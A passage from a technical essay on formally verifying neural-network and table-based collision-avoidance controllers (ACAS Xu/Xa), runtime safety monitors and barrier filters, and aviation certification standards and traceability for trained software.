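The missing scores matter in flight. Sensors are imperfect, so Julian and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as averaging the scores over several positions the intruder might have. Suppose two positions are equally likely. In one, a left turn scores 2 and a right turn 5, and in the other, left scores 40 and right 10. The decisions alone are split, but the average scores, 21 for left and 7.5 for right, clearly favour right. The system also combines scores when there are several intruders, which Boniol and colleagues acknowledge their diagrams cannot do. The diagrams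 exactly reproduce the tables' decisions only for a single intruder whose position is known.

To check a property using decision diagrams, a program builds one diagram for the states the property covers and another for the states where the table gives a forbidden advisory, then combines them into a diagram of the states in both. If no state is in both, the property holds at every grid point. Otherwise, any path in the combined diagram that ends in "yes" gives a counterexample.

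Properties can also compare two measurements. For example, one property that held for all five tables is that a slower intruder approaching from behind never triggers a turn. Boniol and colleagues present the ability to check such comparisons as an advantage over network verifiers, which usually work with a fixed range for each input. But tools such as Reluplex can also handle this comparison, because "the intruder is no faster than the aircraft" is a linear inequality.

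### How closely the networks match the tables

Boniol and colleagues compared each table's decisions with those of its corresponding network. The two agreed on 92 to 99 percent of the "clear of conflict" states but on only 57 to 70 percent of the states that need a turn. An overall average would hide this weakness. If nine in ten states were clear of conflict, agreement of 98 percent on those and 60 percent on the rest would average 94 percent.

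The low figures probably overstate how much the conversion to networks lost. The networks came from the early prototype, whose grid had 120 million points, while the certified tables have about 450 million, so some disagreements may come from changes the designers made to the policy between versions. Each network was also trained for a single time to loss of vertical separation, and Boniol and colleagues do not say whether they tested it only on states with that time. Their measure also treats a weak left turn in place of a strong left turn as a mismatch, the same as a left turn in place of a right turn.

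Newer networks can match their tables more closely. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained networks on simplified open-source tables and compared the two at every grid point. Their best designs matched at least 97 percent of entries, and a small table supplied the rest. But the 97 percent is an overall average, and the horizontal system they used fixes both aircraft's speeds, which makes the policy easier to learn.

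### The ten properties, on networks and on tables

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties to test Reluplex on the 45 networks in 2017. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues apply properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and each of the other six to one network, which gives 186 ACAS Xu cases. Boniol and colleagues checked all ten properties on the certified tables. In the last column, "matching table" means the table for the same previous advisory as the network in the original test.

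| Property | Reluplex on the networks, 2017 | Certified tables, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | Fails on 3 of 5 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" does not have the worst score | Proved for 1, failed on 35 | Fails on 3 of 5 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear" | Proved for 42 | Holds on all 5 |
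| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear" | Proved for 42 | Holds on all 5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Proved for 1 | Fails on 2 of 5, holds on the matching table |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | Proved for 1 | Holds on all 5 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timed out on 1 | Fails on 2 of 5, holds on the matching table |
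| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear" or weak left | Failed on 1 | Holds on the one table it applies to |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | Proved for 1 | Holds on all 5 |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear" | Proved for 1 | Holds on all 5 |

Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties verified on the networks do not hold for the tables themselves. The ten failures in the last column only weakly support this. Four of them concern properties 5 and 7, which Katz and colleagues posed for a single network whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict". Both hold on the table for that advisory. They fail only on tables for aircraft that are already turning, and nobody had claimed that they hold there. An aircraft already in a right turn, for example, may not need a strong right to avoid an intruder from the left.

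The other six failures concern properties 1 and 2, which are about scores. The diagrams contain no scores, so Boniol and colleagues must have checked something else, but they do not say what. The two properties cover the same situations and have identical results on all five tables, as one would expect if both were replaced by the same check, such as whether the table advises "clear of conflict". Requiring that advice would be much stricter than either original property.

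Property 2 had also failed on 35 of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested. They considered this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. Only property 1 could be a case where the networks passed and the tables failed, and confirming that would require comparing the tables' actual scores with a suitable threshold.

Property 8 provides a cleaner contrast, in the opposite direction, because the network can be compared directly with the table it was meant to copy. Reluplex found an input for which the network gave neither of the two permitted advisories. Katz and colleagues confirmed that the network disagreed with the table on that input, so the error came from the conversion to a network. They planned to retrain it.

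Verifying the table also covers fewer cases than verifying the network, because the network proofs apply to every point in a continuous range and the diagrams contain only grid points. If the 39 angles are evenly spaced, they are more than 9 degrees apart. Property 3 allows the intruder's direction to vary by less than 7 degrees, so it would include at most one of those angles. Boniol and colleagues do not report how many grid points each property covered, and a property that covered none would hold automatically.

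### Whether a plain scan would have been enough

Boniol and colleagues call direct verification of the tables computationally prohibitive, which is hard to accept for properties of a single decision. A program can go through a table entry by entry, skip the states that the property doesn't cover, and check the advisory in the rest. They measured an average of 123 microseconds to look up a random state on a desktop computer. At that speed, 90 million lookups take about three hours, and reading the entries in order should be far faster. They also had to read every entry to build the diagrams, and again to validate the code.

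Scanning the tables would also have settled properties 1 and 2, because the tables still have their scores. Exhaustive checking was therefore already possible without the diagrams. The diagrams are better for checking many properties in succession, and they fit on small onboard computers that cannot hold the tables.

In 2017, Reluplex took about 50 hours to prove property 6 for one network, while a scan of the matching table could have settled the same question in hours at most. Verifiers are now faster, and the controller's form no longer makes much practical difference for these properties.

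### Collisions in the closed loop

The ten properties do not include a guarantee that the aircraft avoid each other. Bak and Tran tested whether they do for the prototype networks. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and at once. A near collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally after losing vertical separation.

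The backward search on rounded states started from about 1.27 million small sets of near collisions and usually took less than a minute to find an encounter that led to one. In replays of these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

In one encounter, the aircraft is already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the networks turn it back into that path, causing a collision. In another, a slow aircraft begins to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within the system's range of 60,760 feet, but the two still collide. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range.

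However, range alone may not explain that collision. The slowest aircraft allowed, flying at 100 feet per second, can move about 1,900 feet sideways in 30 seconds with a strong turn. The fastest intruder approaching head-on needs about 47 seconds to reach it, so at least in a head-on encounter, a better sequence of turns would avoid the collision from the same distance.

Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. In batches of 1.5 million encounters, Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft flew at the same altitude, but about one collision in every 14 batches when the altitude difference was changing.

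A safety proof does exist for the rounded system when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. These speeds are close to or above the speed of sound, so the proof excludes nearly all unmanned aircraft. At 964 feet per second, the original networks already allowed a collision.

The proof also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

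### Safe regions for the airliner tables

Closed-loop proofs about a table exist for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, which advises climbs and descents instead of turns. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the system's developers on a version whose two combined tables have about 39 million grid points (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). For each advisory, they derived a formula for its safe region, the set of situations in which following the advisory prevents a near collision. They proved the formulas correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and motion.

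Suppose an airliner in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more, and the pilot responds at once by accelerating upwards at a quarter of gravity. Once the airliner reaches the required rate, it has climbed at least 25t − 39 feet, where t is the number of seconds since the advisory. To avoid a near collision with an intruder that stays at the airliner's original altitude, the airliner must be more than 100 feet above it before they come within 500 feet horizontally. Climbing 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds. If the aircraft approach each other at 800 feet per second, the advisory is safe when they are more than about 4,900 feet apart horizontally at the time it is issued. If the pilot flew level for five seconds before responding, they would need to be another 4,000 feet apart. The full model is stricter because it includes cases where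 the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction during the delay.

This turns a closed-loop requirement into a condition on a single decision, as in the earlier example of the car and the wall. A program can then check whether the advisory at each of the table's grid points lies in its safe region. Jeannin and colleagues considered it infeasible to verify the points directly, but the formula reduced each check to a short calculation. They found parts of the table that were provably safe and others where following the advisory could lead to a near collision, and reported these to the developers.

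Some of the flagged advisories may be harmless, because the method rejects any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, even if the system would correct it a few seconds later. The journal version, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), therefore adds regions for advisories that a later one can correct. It still reports cases in which the table's advice conflicts with the safety theorem. Both versions assume that the intruder flies straight. The 2015 comparison also checked only grid points, whereas the real system blends the scores of neighbouring points.

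*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses the same safe regions to check neural networks that give climb and descent advisories and were trained on a simplified open-source table. A proof that a network always chooses an advisory from its safe region rules out collisions for an encounter of any length. Ordinary network verifiers cannot handle the regions' curved boundaries, so the method first encloses the curves between straight pieces and then checks each apparent counterexample against the exact formula.

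With intruders in level flight and "clear of conflict" advisories excluded, the networks were safe if the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". They were unsafe after each of the six advisories to climb or descend at a minimum rate. In one case, the network reversed a climb advisory to a descent, and a near collision followed six seconds later. The eight analyses took about 28 hours in total on a laptop processor. That is much more computation per controller than evaluating a formula at each grid point, but the network results also cover all the states between grid points.

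### Network or policy

Jeannin's group checked an industrial table computed by an optimiser, whereas Teuber's group checked networks trained to copy a different, simplified table. Both still failed the same kind of proof, so replacing a network with the table it copies would not guarantee safety.

The way the tables are made gives a reason to expect this. Minimising the average penalty produces a policy that gives no alert whenever an alert would reduce the expected collision penalty by less than the penalty for alerting, as in the example with scores of 3 and 5. Such a policy can be the best one for the model and still allow some collisions. A proof of safety has to cover those cases, however rare they are. Jeannin and colleagues describe the same conflict between preventing collisions and avoiding interruptions. An exact copy of the policy, such as a decision diagram, allows the same collisions.

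Other faults probably came from the networks. Property 8 is a confirmed example. Another likely example is an encounter in which Bak and Tran saw the advisory switch from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. The intruder was then passing directly behind the aircraft, and the angle for its direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, so a table can store the same scores for both, but a network receives two very different numbers and may score them differently. Engineers could remove this jump by giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle instead.

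The cause of most of Bak and Tran's collisions is still unknown, because they did not run the same encounters with the table that the networks had copied. Their backward search could do this with few changes, since a network with rounded inputs already behaves like a table. If the table also turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path, retraining the networks to copy it more closely would not help, and the designers would have to change the penalties or the aircraft model.

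## Learned controllers with runtime monitors and backup rules

An engineer who cannot prove that a network is safe may still be able to prove that the machine it controls is safe. One way is to let the network control the machine only while a simpler program could still take over and prevent an accident. The proof then has to cover the simpler program and the moment of takeover, but not the network.

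### The Simplex design

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out this design, called Simplex, in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A Simplex system has an unverified advanced controller, a simple verified backup, and a monitor that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

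*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, remove or change any, and then check in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The final list is always correct, however the fast sorting is done, even if a person does it.

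There may be no quick way to tell whether a steering command is correct, so the monitor checks whether the backup rules could still keep the machine safe after the command. If they could, the monitor lets the command through, whether or not it is a good one.

Simplex was not designed specifically for machine learning. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software is too complex to trust completely. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

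The backup can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup only has to maintain or recover safety. For a delivery robot, stopping may be enough.

### A braking monitor, worked through

Suppose a network chooses a car's acceleration as the car approaches a stationary obstacle. The car can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, its brakes decelerate it at a rate of at least 6 metres per second squared, and a monitor checks the situation every 0.1 seconds.

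At 20 metres per second, the worst the network can do before the next check is accelerate fully. The car then travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes 20.2²/(2 × 6) = 34.0 metres. The monitor must therefore take over when the gap falls below about 36.0 metres. For speed v, maximum acceleration a, guaranteed braking b and time T between checks, the takeover gap is

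vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The proof that the car never hits the obstacle assumes that the car starts out recoverable, meaning that the gap is greater than its stopping distance, v²/(2b). If the gap at a check is larger than the takeover gap, the car will still be recoverable at the next check, because the takeover formula allows for the worst possible command. Otherwise the monitor brakes. Braking at the guaranteed rate shrinks the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount, so the car remains recoverable until it stops. The same argument applies at every check, so it covers a drive of any length.

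This proof does not depend on the network, so it would be the same for a network with a hundred weights or several billion, for one that keeps learning in use, and for a hand-written program full of bugs. If the network gave random commands, the car would drive badly but would not hit the obstacle. By contrast, when Prebet and colleagues tried to verify a car's network itself, they cut it to two layers of 16 neurons because the effort grows exponentially with the network's size.

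A monitor also has an easier calculation than a verifier that works before release. The verifier has to follow a whole range of starting states, often for many seconds, while the monitor starts from the machine's present state and calculates only far enough ahead for the backup to make the machine safe. Where there is no simple formula like the one for stopping distance, the monitor can compute a reachable set while the machine is running, if the onboard computer is fast enough.

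### Blocking or adjusting commands

The braking monitor gives the backup full control, but other methods can leave the network some control. A shield computes which actions are safe in the current state and limits the network to those. The safe-region formulas for ACAS Xa could be used this way. If the network's top-scoring advisory fell outside its safe region, the shield would select the highest-scoring advisory that fell inside its own.

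Shields can also protect a machine while its controller is still training. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) explains that learning by trial and error involves trying bad actions, and one of them may put a very fast aircraft into a state from which it cannot recover. A shield blocks such actions, whereas a penalty in the training reward only discourages them.

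A barrier-function filter changes the network's command only as much as safety requires. It uses a function h that is positive while the machine is safe, and it limits how quickly h may fall, with a tighter limit as h approaches zero. For the earlier car whose controller sets its velocity directly, h can be the distance p to the wall, and the filter can limit the approach speed to 0.5p. The limit is 5 metres per second at 10 metres and 2 metres per second at 4 metres. If the network commands 3 metres per second at 4 metres, the filter reduces it to 2. The permitted speed shrinks with the distance, so the car never reaches the wall.

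The filter uses the same mathematics as a barrier certificate, but it makes any controller meet the safety condition instead of showing that one particular controller is safe. For more complicated machines, filters usually solve a small optimisation problem at each step to find the safe command closest to the one the controller proposed.

### Trials on a fighter jet, a rover and a racing car

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a barrier-function system called Guardrails on a modified F-16 fighter. An aircraft has no simple equivalent of the stopping-distance formula, so Guardrails repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It finds h, the smallest safety margin during the simulated turn, and blends the pilot's command with the backup's. The backup's share is e^(−βh), where β is a constant the designers choose. If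 β is 1, the backup has 5 percent of the control when h is 3, about half when h is 0.7, and all of it when h is zero.

In September 2024 the researchers ran 14 test scenarios over five flights, in which a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between the floor of 18,700 feet and the ceiling of 22,700 feet. Guardrails also turned the aircraft away from a forbidden area as the pilot tried to roll towards it.

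The force on the pilot went outside its intended range of 0.2 to 4 g by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues had limited the commanded force instead of the actual one, relying on a model of the aircraft's response that was simpler than the real response. They suggest adding a safety margin or using a better model.

Guardrails supervised a human pilot in these flights, not a network. The proof holds for either, because it doesn't depend on where the commands come from. But the flights do not show how often a network would reach the limits, or how well it would fly while the filter was altering its commands.

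In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put a monitor around a neural network that steered a small rover along a corridor. As obstacles got closer, the monitor limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated a cyber-attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more, but the monitor slowed it and it completed the course.

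Nesti and colleagues set the rover's speed limits by experiment because its wheels slip on the corridor floor, so its safety is tested rather than proved. They came closer to a proof with their other machine, a motorised pendulum that a network balances upright. They calculated a region from which the backup can restore balance, and the monitor switches to the backup when the pendulum leaves that region. The switch may then come too late, and they acknowledge that a full guarantee would require checking the predicted next state. They omitted this check to save computing time and because the problem never arose in their experiments. In the braking example, the same shortcut would mean that the backup took over only when the gap fell below the current stopping distance of 33.3 metres, which could be too late.

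The monitor also has to keep working if the network's software crashes. Sha therefore requires proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup and that the backup always runs on time. On the pendulum, a command from the network took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, so a command could have been late. Nesti and colleagues switch to the backup when a command is late, and they isolate the network from the monitor with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into separate parts. The proof of the seL4 kernel is useful because other engineers have used seL4 to separate trusted from untrusted software on drones.

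Results from a simulated or model-based filter can look better than they are. In *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026), adding a barrier-function filter to a learned racing controller cut collisions from 0.4 to 0.2 per run and raised the average time from 40.4 to 40.6 seconds. The data cover only five laps, so the drop was probably from two collisions to one. A filter with a valid proof would have allowed none. The expert controller that the network had learned to imitate also averaged 0.4 collisions per run.

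### The aviation standard for monitored systems

The international standards organisation ASTM sets requirements for this kind of design, mainly for unmanned aircraft, in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. The standard calls the untrusted part the "complex function" and surrounds it with four trusted parts: an input manager that checks incoming data, a monitor, a switch and a recovery function.

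The standard separates the limit the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the braking example, the limit is a gap of zero and the threshold is a gap of 36.0 metres. The system covers only situations that both the monitor and a recovery function can handle, so a monitor that detects ice adds no coverage if no recovery function can fly the aircraft safely in ice.

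A complex function is anything that has not gone through accepted aviation development practices. Examples include neural networks and conventional car software that has a long service record but no aviation paperwork. A human can also serve as the complex function. The trusted parts must be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that they were developed rigorously. That evidence need not include a formal proof.

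F3269 therefore classifies software by the evidence behind it, and how it was developed matters only indirectly. ASTM also lists an appendix on a neural network that adapts an unmanned aircraft's flight control in flight. This is the hardest of the four test controllers to verify directly, but a monitor can work the same way on it as on the others.

### Safety nets for collision-avoidance networks

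A monitor like the brake's enforces a simple requirement. For ACAS Xu, engineers may want a stricter guarantee that a network always gives the same advisory as the certified table. A safety net provides this by storing the table's advisory for every situation where the network's differs. During flight, a small program checks whether the current situation is stored. If it is, the aircraft uses the stored advisory, and otherwise it uses the network's. Even a poor network would be acceptable, but it would need a larger safety net.

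In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) built a safety net for part of the ACAS Xu state space. They considered only aircraft with no vertical separation left and fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. They divided the space of the three remaining inputs, the distance and the two angles, into 304,000 boxes with grid points at the corners.

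For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network gives only advisories that the table gives at one of the box's corners. A fast but incomplete verifier ran for about 15 minutes on all the boxes, and then Reluplex and a similar tool ran for 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it left undecided. Boxes without a proof went into the safety net.

In 87 percent of boxes, every corner has the same advisory, so a proof means the network gives that advisory throughout the box. The condition is weaker where the corners differ. If some have "weak left" and others have "strong left", the network may give either advisory anywhere in the box, even at a corner where the table gives the other.

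Christensen and colleagues checked only the grid points, but for the whole of two smaller systems. The last row of the table below is a calculation for comparison: the space needed to list every advisory, at one byte each, without any network. (A MiB is about 1.05 megabytes.)

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
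| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| **Total** | **4.76 MiB** | **222.83 MiB** |
| Plain list of advisories | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that a full ACAS X table needs. The horizontal system would be almost a thousand times smaller by that measure, but the full tables cover far more situations and store a score for every advisory. The researchers caution that a safety net for a production system would be considerably larger than theirs.

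On the same grids, a plain list of advisories would be less than half the size of the horizontal safety net and less than a sixth the size of the vertical one. It would lose nothing, because these networks were trained to output only the best advisory, not the scores. The vertical safety net is large mainly because each stored entry takes about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a tighter format would shrink it to about 20 MiB. A plain list would need about 17 MiB at half a byte per advisory, which is enough to encode the nine possibilities.

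Safety nets may do better on full-size tables, but decision diagrams already store the certified tables' decisions exactly in a few megabytes each. Boniol and colleagues also object that keeping pieces of the table reduces the compression and complicates the system.

Unlike the braking monitor, a safety net works for only one network. If a single weight changes, the network may make new mistakes, and engineers have to repeat the check. A safety net therefore cannot cover a network that keeps learning in use.

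### What happens between grid points

An aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point. The safety nets of Christensen and colleagues round each measurement to the nearest point before looking up an advisory, so every advisory comes from an entry that the researchers checked. But that entry may not suit the aircraft's actual situation. The horizontal system has 41 values for the intruder's direction. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, that is a sideways error of almost 800 feet, more than the 500 feet that counts as a near collision.

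Rounding can also give a different advisory from the original system. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original blends the scores of neighbouring grid points, although Boniol and colleagues describe it as using the nearest point. Suppose lower scores are better, and a left turn scores 10 and a right turn 11 at one point, but 30 and 8 at the next. For an aircraft 40 percent of the way from the first point to the second, the blended scores are 18 for left and 9.8 for right, so blending gives a right turn. Rounding to the first point gives a left turn.

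The proof by boxes covers the space between grid points, but only for one pair of speeds, and it uses the looser condition where advisories differ. Neither guarantee implies the other. Both concern agreement with the table, so a safety net reproduces any collisions that the table's advisories allow.

### What the monitor takes for granted

The braking proof assumes accurate measurements and brakes that deliver the stated deceleration. Under weaker assumptions, the monitor has to take over at a larger gap.

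| Assumption changed | Takeover gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 m |
| The sensor may overstate the gap by 1 m | 37.0 m |
| The sensor may understate the speed by 1 m/s | 39.6 m |
| The monitor checks every 0.5 s | 47.0 m |
| The brakes deliver only 4 m/s², as on a wet road | 53.0 m |

If the designer ignored wet roads, the proof would still be valid, but only for a car that brakes better than the real one does in the wet. If the monitor took over 36 metres from the obstacle and the brakes slowed the car at 4 metres per second squared, the car would hit the obstacle at over 10 metres per second, or about 38 km/h.

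A safety proof for the monitor still depends on a trained network if the monitor gets its sensor data through one. Many vehicles use a trained network to find obstacles in camera images. If it reports a gap of 60 metres when the true gap is 30, the hand-written monitor will let the car drive on. Nobody can write an exact specification for this perception network.

Nesti and colleagues avoid this by giving their monitor only lidar readings, which measure distance directly with laser light. F3269's input manager offers a partial check by comparing measurements with known models of behaviour. For example, it could flag an error if the reported distance to a stationary obstacle jumped from 20 to 60 metres in a tenth of a second. But this check would not reveal that a network had failed to detect the obstacle in the first place.

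Wide safety margins also make a machine less useful. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side margins small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. Guardrails began to intervene well before the F-16 reached its altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. A stronger backup would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control.

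A safe machine may also fail to do its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that runtime filters mainly guard against immediate dangers such as collisions and do not check whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. For example, a warehouse truck could stop safely in front of a fallen box but never complete its delivery.

The truck has a safe state to retreat to, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind. In such cases the backup has to keep operating the machine, so it may be nearly as hard to verify as the controller it replaces. The level turn that Guardrails uses is safe only if no other aircraft is in the way, and Singletary and colleagues leave the problem of avoiding nearby aircraft to future work.

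### How the law may classify a monitored machine

Adding a hand-written monitor may change a machine's legal category. The Machinery Regulation's strictest procedure covers a learned system only if it ensures a safety function. If a hand-written monitor does the emergency braking on a driverless warehouse truck, a network that only steers the truck might not need outside assessment, even if it keeps learning in use. The monitor itself could still need outside assessment.

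An assessor might object that the network's good steering prevents far more collisions than the monitor does. The manufacturer could best reply with a proof that the truck is safe however badly the network steers. This reply would not work for a design like Nesti's rover, whose side margins are adequate partly because the network normally commands no more than 1 metre per second.

The table applies the same reasoning to four versions of the truck. The legal answers are interpretations, and the strict procedure would apply only if the learned part also counted as self-evolving.

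| Design | Does the safety proof depend on the learned part? | Does the learned part ensure a safety function? |
|---|---|---|
| A network steers, and a hand-written monitor with a laser scanner brakes | No | Probably not |
| The same, but a camera network tells the monitor how far away obstacles are | Yes | Probably yes |
| A hand-written program steers, and a trained network decides when to brake | Yes | Yes |
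| A network with a safety net chooses avoidance manoeuvres | Yes, though engineers can check every grid point | Yes |

For the first three designs, the legal test gives the same result as the proof. Whether a part ensures safety is close to whether the proof relies on it, so this test matches the proof better than the Regulation's test based on how a controller was made. The safety net is harder to classify. Its commands are identical to those of a stored table at every grid point, but a network still produces nearly all of them, so the manufacturer would face the unresolved question of whether a frozen network is self-evolving.

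Under the AI Act, a monitored network would probably still be an AI system, since the definition depends on how a system produces its outputs. The monitor could affect whether the network is a safety component, which depends partly on whether a failure of the network would endanger someone. With a reliable monitor, a failure of the network alone should endanger nobody, but a regulator could judge the network as if the monitor were absent.

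A monitor would be useful even if the strict rules did apply, because the Machinery Regulation requires a self-evolving machine to stay within its defined movement space. If the truck's network keeps learning, a monitor that stops the truck at the boundary may be the only practical way to prove that the truck stays inside.

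## Traceable requirements and behaviour that changes after release

Aviation regulators treat trained software differently from hand-written software mainly because they want to know whether a manufacturer can trace each part of a controller to a requirement, and whether the controller's behaviour will change after release. They are less concerned that trained software is harder to prove safe. A legal line between programmed and trained systems may therefore fit concerns about traceability and stable behaviour better than it fits what can be formally verified.

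### From a requirement to a line of code

DO-178C is the standard that American and European aviation authorities accept for airborne software. It sets five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. At the upper levels, developers divide each requirement into more detailed ones until they can write code for each. They record the links in both directions, so an assessor can trace a requirement to its code and tests, or a line of code back to the requirement that explains it.

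In the hand-written braking rule, the term v²/(2b) traces to the requirement to stop in time, and vT traces to the delay between decisions. If an assessor found a line that added three metres in reverse gear, but no requirement covered reverse, either a requirement would be missing or the line would be a mistake.

Developers also write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests ran. At Level C the tests must run every statement. At Level B they must also make every decision come out both ways, and at Level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the result on its own. Suppose a car brakes if the gap is short and the car is moving, or if the driver presses the pedal. Four of the eight combinations are enough for Level A:

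| Gap short? | Car moving? | Pedal pressed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
| No | Yes | No | Don't brake |
| Yes | No | No | Don't brake |
| Yes | No | Yes | Brake |

The first two rows differ only in the gap, the first and third only in whether the car is moving, and the last two only in the pedal. Passing these tests does not prove the program correct. The measurement is mainly useful for exposing code that the requirements do not account for, because tests written from the requirements tend to miss that code.

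### Why weights have no such links

The code that runs a neural network is a few loops of multiplication and addition. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100 percent coverage. This coverage does not account for the weights, which the network's behaviour depends on.

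Engineers also cannot trace a learned controller's individual parameters to requirements. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and no requirement gives a value for any of them. Training the network again would produce different weights but similar behaviour. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, contrasts source code that engineers can trace to requirements with a low-level design that "the machine" developed, which they cannot trace directly.

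A network's weights are hard to trace to requirements when they are trained rather than calculated by hand. In the two-unit network that steers the warehouse truck, 0.5 comes from the requirement to move halfway back to the line and 0.4 from the steering limit, so an engineer who calculated the weights by hand could trace all of them. The trained three-unit network that roughly returns the larger of two numbers has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, which correspond to nothing in its specification. How a controller was made therefore predicts traceability better than it predicts provability, although a very small trained network may be simple enough for engineers to link its weights to requirements afterwards.

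DO-178C requires less traceability for minor functions. At Level D, it requires neither coverage measurements nor links down to the source code. Collins Aerospace chose this level for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower algorithm. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the method Collins would use to show that the network complies with existing rules.

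### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers of trained systems for "learning assurance", evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the system meets its requirements. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They keep records that let an auditor reconstruct how they produced each version of the network. They check the network's performance and robustness after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer.

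These records link a requirement to a dataset, a training run and a version of the network. They can help an engineer find the cause of a fault, such as too few night-time training examples. But they do not explain individual weights, and a network with complete records can still behave badly in a situation nobody tested.

EASA describes Issue 02 of its concept paper, from 2024, as a first set of usable objectives and not as definitive guidance, though the agency can apply it to individual projects. Proposed Issue 03 is dated June 3, 2026, and was open for consultation until August 12. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Symbolic AI includes systems that reason from knowledge people wrote down, so the guidance is expanding beyond trained software.

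The formal rules are also at the proposal stage. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

The planned international standard for trained systems is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 (previously AS6983) in the United States. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed the standard as under development, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of December 31, 2026. The first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use, and only up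 to Level C.

### Replacing an estimate with a complete check

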